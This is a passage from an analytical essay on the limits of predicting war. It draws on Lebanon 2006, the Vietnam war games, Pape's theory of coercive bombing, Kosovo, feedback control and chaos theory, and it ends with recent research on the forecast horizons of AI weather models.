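Kerch writes in *An Analysis of Second Lebanon War and its Impact on United States Military Strategy* that Israel's government wrongly believed a massive air campaign would bring Hezbollah and the Lebanese government to the negotiating table with fewer civilian casualties and no need for ground troops. A US Army study that Mattis quotes found that supporters of effects-based operations in the Israeli military thought precision strikes on critical systems could completely immobilise an enemy. They also hoped to create a "cognitive perception of defeat"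 in the enemy, which requires the hardest kind of behavioural prediction.

Hezbollah kept fighting, and Israel sent in ground troops after all. The foreword to the Army study, Matthews's *We Were Caught Unprepared*, calls the outcome at best a stalemate for Israel. Lambeth (2012), in *Israel's Second Lebanon War Reconsidered*, calls the war by far the Israeli military's most inconclusive performance since 1948.

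Mattis concluded from several postwar assessments that overreliance on effects-based concepts was one of the main causes of the failure, while accepting that there were others. Those others were substantial:

- **Training.** Matthews found that after years of fighting Palestinian insurgents, the army had serious problems switching to major combat. Only some special forces had trained for southern Lebanon, according to Middle East Forum's *How Israel Bungled the Second Lebanon War*.
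- **Equipment and intelligence.** The Middle East Forum adds that most tanks lacked an available anti-missile system and that the air force had no bunker-busting bombs. The heads of military intelligence had data on Hezbollah's positions but did not pass it to the units in the field.
- **Command.** Writing in the Naval War College Review, Lambeth (2012) blames decisions at the top more than air power. Leaders misjudged Hezbollah's nature and aims, and announced goals that no politically acceptable use of force could achieve. The Winograd Commission, the Israeli government's own inquiry, placed the main responsibility on the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of staff.

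The doctrine was probably an important cause, since it encouraged leaders to think they could avoid a ground war. But nobody can say how a well-trained army with the same doctrine would have performed. Some of the failures also fit the knowledge view better, because Israel had information that never reached the people who needed it.

Lambeth's criticism of the goals also weakens Lebanon as evidence that war is unpredictable. If no acceptable use of force could have achieved those goals, a competent forecaster could have predicted the failure. Mattis makes a similar forecast when he writes that a concept contrary to war's fundamental nature "will always come up short". It is often easier to predict that a plan will fail than to predict what will happen instead.

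Hezbollah predicted Israel's military habits well, but it seems not to have foreseen the Israeli cabinet's decision, on a particular day, to go to war. In a summary by INSS, an Israeli research institute, its researcher Amir Kulick says that Hezbollah had long prepared for Israel to rely on precision firepower, and so planned to keep attacking Israel's home front for as long as possible, even under massive bombardment. But Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said about two weeks after the ceasefire that he would not have ordered the raid had he known that it would lead to such a war.

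### Whether machines lack the right kind of inference

The critics above were writing about human staffs with databases. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, apply the in-principle view to AI. They argue that command depends on abduction, or reasoning from a puzzling observation to its best explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. They hold that neither can substitute for the other, so no amount of data or computing power will produce an AI commander.

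Suppose an enemy convoy stops short of a town. A system that has learned from past convoys might report that most of those that stopped were short of fuel. A commander might guess that the convoy is a decoy for an attack coming from elsewhere. If no earlier convoy was a decoy, counting past cases will never suggest this explanation. Hunter and Bowen have picked an important skill in abduction, which *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), published by the CIA, describes as the most commonly used kind of inference in intelligence.

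Their argument looked stronger in 2023 than it does now. It concerns narrow AI, and a note in the article dismisses general AI as science fiction with no known research programme that could lead to it. Since then, general-purpose models have become good at tracing faults in software they have never seen. To do this, a model has to propose a possible cause, test it, and propose another if the test rules it out. Whether this is called abduction or very elaborate induction, the model finds the fault. How a system was trained therefore does not determine what kinds of inference it can make.

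Hunter and Bowen also regard undecidability as a major hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly. They cite a proof that the card game *Magic: The Gathering* can give rise to such problems. However, people play the game well without solving every possible position, and a planner likewise needs good answers to the situations that actually come up. Undecidability also gives human commanders no advantage unless they can do something no algorithm can.

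Other critics mistake the difficulty of predicting a living enemy for a limitation of machines. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that inanimate machines cannot predict outcomes in a human world full of interaction, friction and chance. But Clausewitz's point was that the enemy is alive and reacts, which makes the enemy hard for anyone to predict. A living forecaster will not necessarily do better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an assessment of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

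### Prediction and judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make a more durable argument. They define prediction as filling in missing information, and judgement as deciding how much to value each outcome. When prediction becomes easier, organisations make more predictions and need more judgement to use them. For example, an AI may estimate the chance that a strike will kill civilians, but someone still has to decide what chance is acceptable.

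In their account, machines do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Automation is dangerous when goals are clear but data are poor, because a weapon may assign high confidence to the wrong target and attack it. People and machines should work together when data are plentiful but judgements are difficult, as in much intelligence work. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and judgements are difficult.

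AI progress has weakened the part of the argument about data. Goldfarb and Lindsay described machine learning as it stood in 2020, when a system usually needed many examples of a task. Newer models apply general knowledge to unfamiliar tasks and often need only a few examples or none. This should help with rare events such as wars, though it does not reveal what a secretive cabinet is thinking. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to end strategic surprise, partly because data will often be missing, corrupted or faked.

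The part about judgement has held up better. A model may be able to infer what its government would want in a new situation, and might do so more consistently than a tired officer. But however good the forecast, the government still has to decide what it is willing to kill people for. This limits what prediction can be used for, but it doesn't show that the enemy is unpredictable.

Goldfarb and Lindsay come closest to the in-principle view when they discuss how an enemy would respond to AI. If AI becomes good at solving a given problem, they write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". The adversary might adopt new tactics, pursue unexpected aims or corrupt the data that the AI learns from. It might also attack the other side's judgement, for example by presenting targets that are legally or morally controversial. Better AI does not clearly weaken this argument, because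 an adversary gains more by disrupting good predictions than poor ones.

### Variables, free will and closed systems

A system can have a vast number of variables and still be predictable, so Mattis's appeal to an infinite number of them does not by itself show that war is unpredictable. A litre of air contains about 25 sextillion (2.5 × 10²²) molecules, far more parts than any war has, yet engineers can easily predict its pressure. They don't need to know what each molecule does, because the random differences between molecules largely cancel out in the average. This is the form of chance that Poincaré thought statistics could handle.

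The method works when the parts are many and mostly independent. How the parts depend on one another matters more than how many there are. If each of 10,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of deserting and they decide separately, the number of deserters will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100. But soldiers watch each other. If each is much more likely to run when others do, the same army may lose a few dozen soldiers or most of its strength, depending on what the first few do. A cabinet of fifteen ministers is even harder to predict, because there are too few people to average over and they have all been arguing with each other.

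Free will does not rule out prediction either. Drivers freely choose when to leave for work, yet the roads fill up at the same time every weekday. Even a single free choice can be easy to predict, such as a driver braking for a child in the road. Mattis's examples, courage and resolve, are fairly lasting traits that people who know a leader can try to assess. A choice would be unpredictable if it had no reliable connection to the person's character, aims or circumstances, but it would then seem more random than resolute.

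Mattis's exception for closed systems such as power grids also makes his position less absolute than it sounds. In the first seconds after a strike on a grid, the result depends almost entirely on engineering, but over the following weeks it depends more and more on operators, repair crews and the government's decisions about which districts get electricity first. Whether a system counts as closed therefore depends partly on how far ahead the planner is looking, and Mattis's claim becomes one about which events planners can predict, how accurately, and for how long.

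This more modest form of the view is much easier to defend, because one uncertain step can limit a whole plan even if the rest of the war is predictable. If even the best possible forecaster could give no more than a 60% chance that an enemy cabinet will decide as the planner wants, a plan that needs that decision has at most a 60% chance of success. Plans to paralyse a government or make it give way usually depend on at least one such decision.

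A defender of this view still has to explain why the best possible forecaster would be stuck at 60%. The reason could be chaos, if differences too small to measure could tip the decision. It could be reflexivity, if ministers were mainly trying to guess what others expected them to do. Or it could be counter-adaptation, if the cabinet knew what the attacker was counting on and chose something else. Forecasting less far ahead would reduce the problem of chaos, and keeping forecasts secret might reduce the problem of reflexivity. Neither would fully deal with an enemy that assumes it is being modelled and deliberately varies its behaviour.

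## The view that prediction was not the obstacle

People who hold the other-obstacle view deny that the outcome depended on predicting what an enemy would do. Mattis and the supporters of better models all assume that it did, though they disagree about whether anyone could have made such predictions. Some who hold the other-obstacle view think that governments ignored good forecasts, or bombed on a mistaken theory of what makes an enemy give in. Others think a capable attacker does not need to predict far ahead, because it can adjust as the war goes on.

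### The war games of 1964

Early in 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's factories. He thought this would make its leaders rein in the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, because Ho Chi Minh now had "an industrial complex to protect". In this short effects-based plan, the threat had to change a leader's decision before it could affect the insurgency.

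In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Harold Ford, a CIA officer who worked on the agency's Vietnam estimates, describes a study of the proposed bombing. A small group of intelligence officers under Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks on it and concluded that the bombing would not work. They expected Hanoi to hold out and answer escalation with escalation, because it cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its industry.

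The Joint Chiefs of Staff tried a similar idea in a war game, Sigma I-64, from 6 to 9 April. The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players. The Blue team, playing the United States, bombed the North, and some of its members firmly believed in victory through air power. According to Ford, by the end the North had taken heavy damage but was still increasing its pressure on the South. Blue could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. Senior officials played a second version in September, with a similar result.

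The Pentagon ran the Sigma wargames from 1962 to 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the main result stayed the same even as the scenarios, rules and players changed. The US team kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into submission, and North Vietnam kept fighting.

An intelligence panel explained in November 1964 that most North Vietnamese lived by farming, in villages that largely supported themselves. Wrecking the country's industry would therefore weaken its armed forces without much changing most people's daily lives. The panel thought the leaders valued what they had built but would probably accept some damage in a test of wills.

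These were behavioural forecasts, the kind that Mattis thought impossible, and they were right about the bombing campaign that began in 1965. The forecasters had no elaborate model and relied mainly on understanding what Hanoi wanted. However, their question was fairly coarse, since it is easier to predict that a government will hold out than when it will negotiate and on what terms.

The Hoover Institution credits the games with other correct predictions, including the dates on which the bombing would start and American Marines would land at Da Nang. These predictions are less impressive than they sound, because the designers of the September game wrote the order to send Marines to Da Nang into its opening scenario, and American officials presumably knew something of their government's plans. Schneider herself warned an audience at Hoover against judging a game by whether it predicted the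 future accurately.

### Why the forecasts changed so little

General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that somebody had rigged the April game. According to Schneider and Ganz, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also attacked the games. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

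George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks that a recent war game had shown to be ineffective. On 5 October Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and Bundy a long memorandum that included a political settlement among its options. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the memorandum records no formal discussion of it until 7 November. Ball later recalled that Rusk and Bundy treated the memorandum as a diversion from the question of how to win the war.

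It is unclear how much of this reached President Lyndon Johnson. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results of the games got past McNamara. But Robert Johnson thought the president had probably read his group's findings, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a Los Angeles Times article by Kempster (1985).

Robert Johnson also offered the explanation that officials felt they had no alternative, because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early communist takeover and were not prepared to accept one. His own group could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a takeover. A government told that every option ends badly may well choose the one that postpones the loss, however good the forecast is.

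This is fairly strong evidence that accurate forecasting is not enough. But the good forecasts are easier to pick out now than they were in 1964, when Rostow and the Joint Chiefs were also telling officials that bombing would help. The official intelligence record was also mixed. In April 1963 a national estimate concluded that communist progress in South Vietnam had been "blunted" and that the situation was improving. Less than four weeks later, riots in Hue began the crisis that ended in the murder of the South's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. The analysts' first draft had been much gloomier, but the director of the CIA sent it back and told them to consult officials who were running the war. The forecasts published as the war on Iran began in 2026 raise the same problem, since many people make predictions before a war and some will turn out to be right.

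An AI with a long record of scored forecasts would be harder to dismiss than a four-day game. The Vietnam case therefore partly supports the knowledge view, because officials lacked a forecaster whose reliability they could check. But a general who disliked an AI's forecast could still say that its makers had biased it against air power, and an adviser could keep the forecast from the president.

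### When bombing coerces

Planners may also have had the wrong theory. Pape (1996) argues in *Bombing to Win* that air power coerces a government when it attacks the government's military strategy, and seldom when it attacks the economy, the people or the leaders. If Pape is right, planners who followed Warden's rings from the centre outwards were mostly choosing the wrong targets, and more accurate forecasts of bomb damage would only have helped them carry out a poor plan.

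Robert Pape, an American political scientist, divides coercive bombing into four strategies:

- **Punishment** hurts civilians or the economy so that the government gives in or the people turn against it.
- **Risk** raises the damage gradually, giving the government time to concede before worse follows.
- **Decapitation** attacks leaders and their communications.
- **Denial** persuades the government that it cannot win what it is fighting for, which is usually territory.

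In a later article, *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape counts 40 strategic air campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Denial was the usual reason for success. Punishment rarely if ever worked, and decapitation rarely won concessions unless the attacker also used something more effective.

Pape supports this by comparing two American campaigns in Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 the United States bombed the North heavily and achieved nothing politically. In 1972 a very similar campaign brought the North to the negotiating table and halted its operations in the South for several years, though it killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage than the earlier one. Pape attributes the difference to the North's switch from guerrilla warfare, which bombing could do little to stop, to a massive conventional invasion. Aircraft and the South Vietnamese army could together defeat such an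 invasion.

Pape calls the most effective method "hammer and anvil". Ground troops threaten the enemy's army. If it gathers to resist them, aircraft destroy it, and if it scatters, the ground troops defeat it piece by piece. The attacker doesn't need to know which the enemy commander will choose, so this method needs much less psychological prediction than Rostow's threat did. But effects-based planning promised a cheap victory, and Pape reckons that successful coercion is seldom much faster or cheaper than fighting on to complete victory.

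*When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001), a statistical study of every attempt at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999, provides similar evidence. Coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was more vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

A theory of coercion is still a kind of prediction, because it states how governments generally react. A superhuman modeller could study the same 40 campaigns and might confirm Pape's pattern or find a better one. Pape also writes that effective air power depends fundamentally on understanding the enemy, so his work does not show that knowledge was unimportant. It does count against planners who wanted ever more detailed databases. Those planners needed a better general rule, which careful reading of history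 might have supplied.

### Kosovo as a counterexample

Pape's critics most often point to NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia over Kosovo. Venable and Lukasik argue in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (2021) that attacks on Serbian forces in Kosovo, which Pape's theory seems to recommend, did little to stop the ethnic cleansing there. Milosevic became more willing to negotiate only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. They acknowledge that diplomatic and economic pressure also mattered.

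Pape thinks Milosevic mainly feared an invasion. NATO had put more than 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and was widening the supply roads in Albania. The bombing had killed about 500 Serbian civilians, a low toll by historical standards, and attacks on new strategic targets were becoming less frequent.

Byman and Waxman, in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, think the bombing worked in combination with other pressures, which included the threat of a ground assault, the Albanian rebels of the Kosovo Liberation Army, and weakening Russian support for Serbia. If so, it may be impossible to separate their effects. Pape's categories also partly overlap. Venable and Lukasik point out that an attack on military leaders could count as decapitation or as denial.

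This reply makes prediction more important. Under Pape's theory, an attacker can follow a fairly simple rule about armies and territory, but if Byman and Waxman are right, the attacker has to judge how several pressures will together affect one particular leader, with few similar cases to learn from.

### Correcting course instead of forecasting

Drivers keep looking at the road and correcting the car's direction, rather than working out every turn of the wheel before leaving home. Engineers call this feedback control, which relies on repeated measurement and correction instead of one long forecast.

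Suppose an attacker's picture of a war starts with a 1% error that doubles at each step, as errors can in a chaotic system. The table compares one long forecast with a process that measures the situation again every three steps, which resets the error to 1%.

| Step | One long forecast | Reset every three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 8%, then reset to 1% |
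| 4 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 32% | 4% |
| 6 | 64% | 8%, then reset to 1% |

The long forecast's error passes 50% by the sixth step, while the corrected error never exceeds 8%. After *n* steps, a starting error *e* has grown to *e* × 2ⁿ, so to stay below 10% for 30 steps without correction, the attacker would need a starting error of about one part in ten billion. With a correction every three steps, measurements accurate to 1% keep the error below 10% for as long as the war lasts.

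Critics have used this argument against a claim by AI Impacts, a research group, that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do. The group's example was pinball, where small differences in the ball's position grow with each bounce. The critics replied that expert players still score very highly by catching the ball on the flippers, aiming it at ramps that bring it back, and keeping it away from the parts of the table where nobody can predict its path. Similarly, the fast controls of a fusion reactor can hold a turbulent plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. On this argument, speed, foresight and force can partly replace one another, so a controller that reacts very quickly can manage with poor forecasts and small pushes.

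The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen reached a similar conclusion in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). They modelled a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment and incurs a loss with each adjustment. Good short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones, because the decision-maker can adjust again later. Short-range predictability can be much more important than long-range predictability, even when these losses are large and the distant future is very uncertain. However, their model does not include an opponent trying to defeat the decision-maker.

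Even the best controller must predict a little. A pinball player needs to know what the flipper will do to the ball, and an attacker needs to know at least whether more bombing will make a government more or less willing to give in. If it makes the government less willing, an attacker who responds to resistance by bombing more will move further from the goal with every correction.

The gradual bombing of North Vietnam was a rough attempt at steering. Washington had many chances to adjust the pressure it applied, but Hanoi mostly did not respond to that kind of pressure.

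### Enough responses to match the enemy

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states a system can be in, and regarded control as the reduction of variety. *Adaptation, Learning, and the Art of War* (Kato, 2014) applies his ideas to the military.

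Suppose an opponent has *D* possible moves, a controller has *R* possible responses, and no single response produces the same result against two different moves. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. Against twelve moves, a controller with four responses leaves at least three possible outcomes. It would need at least twelve responses to guarantee a single outcome.

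This partly favours superhuman modelling, since an AI could devise and keep ready many more responses than a human staff, though it would still need aircraft, troops and diplomats to carry them out. The law also implies that vague aims require fewer responses than precise ones. An attacker who insists on one particular peace settlement needs all twelve responses, while one who would accept any of three outcomes might manage with four.

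An opponent can also change what it is trying to protect. Kato notes that a system under attack can keep control by adapting its goals so that it no longer needs what is under threat. Rostow expected Ho Chi Minh to protect the North's factories. If Hanoi's leaders could accept losing the factories, Rostow's threat lost most of its force.

### Where steering breaks down

Delay is often the most serious problem. In the example above, suppose each measurement takes one step to reach the attacker. The error has grown to 2% by the time the correction arrives, and it reaches 16% before the next one. With a delay of three steps, it reaches 64%, the same as in the uncorrected forecast. Even an AI that read every report immediately could not make a cabinet reveal a change of mind any sooner.

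Poor observation causes similar problems. If the attacker can measure the situation only to within 10%, the error grows to 80% in three steps. Attackers can often count destroyed bridges this accurately, but they are much less likely to measure a government's resolve this well. The failures of damage assessment in 2003 suggest that even measurements of physical damage fail in practice.

Some acts cannot be undone, such as killing a leader whose successor turns out to be worse. Others can be undone in theory, but governments find it very hard to do so. Robert Johnson's group warned that once the bombing of North Vietnam began, the United States would find it much harder to de-escalate. It advised deciding beforehand how far to go if the bombing failed. Ball warned that "once on the tiger's back" the country could not be sure of choosing where to get off. An attacker that plans to correct mistakes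 later should therefore favour actions it can stop, even if they are less powerful.

The opponent also corrects its course. Kato describes two adapting sides as control loops that act on each other, and argues that a side gains a lasting advantage only if it affects its surroundings more than they affect it. A faster side may be able to do this, because it can change its plan before the slower one has understood the last change. But a defender does not always need to react quickly. If it can wait, it can let the other side run out of corrections. In the first Sigma game, in 1962, the Red team described its aim as winning "even though it might take years", while Blue's aim seemed to be not to lose.

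Steering therefore works best when the attacker gets quick, accurate reports and can undo what it has done, as in guiding a missile or managing a supply line. It can also help with a whole campaign by showing early that a plan is failing. It is much less useful for a single attack meant to make a government collapse overnight.

### Coercing and disabling

The plans discussed so far mostly aim to make an enemy choose something. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished this from taking what one wants. A robber can threaten a shopkeeper until the shopkeeper opens the safe, or can blow the safe open. The threat is coercion, which works only if the victim decides to comply, while blowing the safe open is what Schelling called brute force, which can succeed whatever the victim decides. Disabling an enemy so that it cannot resist is also brute force.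 An attacker who wants only to disable the enemy does not need to predict what anyone will decide, which was much of the appeal of Warden's strategic paralysis.

Bence (2000), an Air Force officer who compares the two theorists in *Warden Vs Pape*, objects that Warden assumes an attacker can destroy the physical side completely, even though North Vietnam kept fighting despite enormous damage. Bence also argues that Warden's theory ends up relying on coercion, since it aims to put unbearable psychological pressure on the enemy's leaders so that they make concessions. A planner who relies on that pressure still has to predict the leaders' choices.

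The attacker also has to keep the system disabled. People repair what an attacker breaks and find ways round what they cannot repair, as the Iraqis did with their bridges in 1991. Even a fairly modest repair effort can keep much of a system running. If the attacker breaks a certain share of the working parts each week and crews repair the same share of the broken ones, about half of the system will stay in operation. The attacker can push that lower by attacking faster, but must keep up the faster pace for as long as it wants the effect.

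Ukraine's electricity supply is the best recent example. Russia began large-scale attacks on it in October 2022, and millions of Ukrainians spent that winter with rolling blackouts. Engineers repeatedly repaired the same sites, partly with equipment from abroad. Operators rationed power on a schedule, hospitals and households ran generators, and the country could import power from the European grid, which it had joined in March 2022. By April 2023 Ukraine was exporting electricity again. Russia attacked on a larger scale in the spring of 2024, and by that summer Ukraine had lost more than half of its pre-war generating capacity to occupation, destruction and damage. Blackouts became much worse, but the government, the army and the railways kept working.

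Ukraine had unusual advantages: air defences, wealthy allies, a good deal of spare capacity left from Soviet times, and falling demand for electricity as people fled and factories closed. An attacker with full control of the air could do more, as the US-led coalition did in 1991 when it shut down Iraq's grid within days. Russia probably also hoped to wear down the public's will, so the campaign is a test of coercion as well as of disabling a country. It still shows how much of a society can keep going on a damaged grid.

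An attacker who wants to disable a country for a few days can mostly rely on physical and functional predictions. One who wants to disable it for a year also has to predict whether repair crews will go out under fire, whether neighbouring countries will send equipment, and whether the public will accept rationing or riot. An attacker who wants the power stations and factories for its own use has to keep them usable and persuade or coerce people to run them.

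## How far chaos limits forecasts

An attacker who plans far ahead needs to know how quickly a forecast goes bad. In a chaotic system a small error grows roughly exponentially, at least while it stays small. If the forecaster's starting error is *e₀*, then after a time *t* the error is about

*e*(*t*) = *e₀* exp(*λt*)

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which two nearly identical states of the system move apart. The forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest the user can tolerate, *D*. It therefore lasts for

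*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*D*/*e₀*)

If *D* is the error from just quoting the long-run average, *T* is the prediction horizon, the time beyond which the forecast is no better than that average.

The starting error is inside a logarithm, so each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, about 2.3/*λ*. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds 3.3 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds 20. The formula also overstates how far ahead a real forecast can reach, because it assumes a perfect model, and a model with mistakes adds new errors at every step.

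### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Researchers at AI Impacts calculated how fast small differences grow on a simplified pinball table. It has three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next, and a ball that never slows down. If two balls approach a bumper on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they strike its curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If the bumper's radius is *R* and the distance to the next one is *L*, the gap between the balls grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R* on the way there. On this table, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce.

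| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about four bounces. After twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than a bumper's radius, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. Measuring to less than an atom's width doesn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. A superintelligence with better cameras and a better-made table might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but it could not predict it much past twelve.

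### Exact paths and odds

This ceiling applies to the exact path of one ball. Someone who had watched ten thousand balls could still say how long a ball usually stays among the bumpers and how often it leaves on the left. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the introduction to the AI Impacts work on chaos, Heninger and Johnson (2023) accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and they think a superintelligence could predict them better than people do. But they describe two kinds of chaos in which even the odds are hard to know. In one, the odds drift unpredictably, and in the other, the system can settle into quite different long-run patterns depending on how it starts.

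Weather forecasters already work with averages and odds. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The European weather centre ECMWF says that monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, are predictable months ahead. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) describes an AI model that ignores fine detail and forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The model roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

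For shorter periods, forecasters run the same model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. If it rains in 15 of the runs, they can give a 30% chance of rain. The spread of the runs also shows how far to trust the forecast, since the atmosphere is much more predictable on some days than on others. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, the Oxford physicist Palmer (2024) describes how relief agencies decide in advance how likely a disaster must be before they act. Once the forecast passes that threshold, they send food, medicine and shelter before the storm arrives.

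A military planner could use odds in the same way, but whereas weather forecasters can check their 30% forecasts against thousands of days, a modeller of governments under attack has only a few dozen air campaigns to learn from. A plan with several steps also needs more than odds, because each step has to follow from the one before it. The planner may know that about a third of governments in this position fall within a year, but the plan may need this one to fall in March, before an ally's election.

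### Lorenz's finite horizon

According to the formula, a forecaster who kept halving the starting error could predict as far ahead as they liked, though each extra day would take more effort than the last. But Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who did much to found chaos theory, argued in 1969 that weather forecasts have a fixed limit. Two states of the atmosphere that start almost the same, he wrote, will differ completely after a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

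The atmosphere has motions of many sizes, and forecast errors grow faster in the smaller ones. In a 1972 talk, Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in its individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The small errors then spread to the larger motions. Finer measurements remove the large, slow-growing errors but leave the small, fast-growing ones.

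Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Say it can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Engineers then halve the width of the boxes. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast as those at the old one, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds only half of that, and so on:

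7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original range. These numbers are illustrative, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly impose such a limit. In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer, Döring and Seregin found evidence for one in simulations and operational forecasts, but they thought it came and went with the state of the atmosphere.

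The best evidence for a limit comes from simulations. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a conventional physics-based model with starting errors ranging from today's size down to a thousandth of it. The first tenfold reduction in error lengthened the forecasts steadily, as the simple formula predicts. After that the gains shrank, and the forecast range levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much error the user will tolerate and on the model being right about storms and clouds, though the same levelling-off appeared at all three resolutions they tested this way.

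### A month of weather, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, which takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. Repeating this step gives a forecast of any length. They started 732 forecasts, two a day throughout 2020, from a standard reconstruction of that year's weather.

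They then compared each forecast with the weather that had actually occurred, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have made it more accurate, and reran it with those changes. They did this first for a two-day forecast and then for longer and longer ones. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so the new starting conditions were not obviously less plausible than the old ones.

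On average, this cut the error on day ten by 86%, and the smallest improvement among the 732 forecasts was 77%. A more precise version covered 32 days for 61 of the starting dates. Those forecasts had practical skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim said so, and claimed only that such starting conditions exist. But if Lorenz was right about the real atmosphere, no starting conditions should give a skilful forecast that far ahead.

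Selz and Craig's findings cast doubt on all work of this kind, because a model that gets the growth of small errors wrong can't reliably measure how far those errors limit forecasts. They gave six AI weather models, including GraphCast, nearly identical starting conditions and tracked how quickly the forecasts diverged. In the physics-based model, tiny differences grew extremely fast wherever there were storms and heavy rain. None of the AI models reproduced this properly. Some showed no fast growth, which would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others, including GraphCast, the fast growth came from numerical noise such as rounding errors, and in two models it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

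Vonich and Hakim reasonably answered that they had compared GraphCast's forecasts with the real weather, not with another run of GraphCast, so an unrealistically calm model would not by itself explain the match. They suggested that small-scale errors might affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought.

Their own experiments have weakened this answer. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so many of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted some of GraphCast's internal settings to fit the known weather. This cut the ten-day error by 76%, almost the same as the 79% they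 got by adjusting the starting conditions. A close match to the known weather therefore doesn't show that the adjusted starting conditions were the true ones.

They also tried accepting changes to the starting conditions only when the changes improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's improvement then fell from 79% to 31%. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because they can't fully separate real corrections from overfitting, which is matching the details of known cases in ways that don't carry over to new ones. For now, a limit of about two weeks for day-to-day weather is better supported, but the question isn't settled.

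### Forecasting better by leaving things out

The AI weather models are still very good at ordinary forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are accurate, yet fail to show the butterfly effect, because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models therefore learn how clouds and eddies affect large weather systems on average, the paper argues, without picking up the errors that grow quickly within the clouds.

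Pangu-Weather has separate versions trained to step forward by 24 hours or by one hour. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared the two by running each continuously. The 24-hour version made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, which had learned from much finer changes, did so for two days, and its small errors grew more like those in a physics-based model. The researchers also tested AI models on a simple mathematical system where they could control everything. Models trained on complete data forecast its large-scale behaviour about seven times worse than models trained on coarse data. The coarse models were still chaotic, but their errors grew more slowly.

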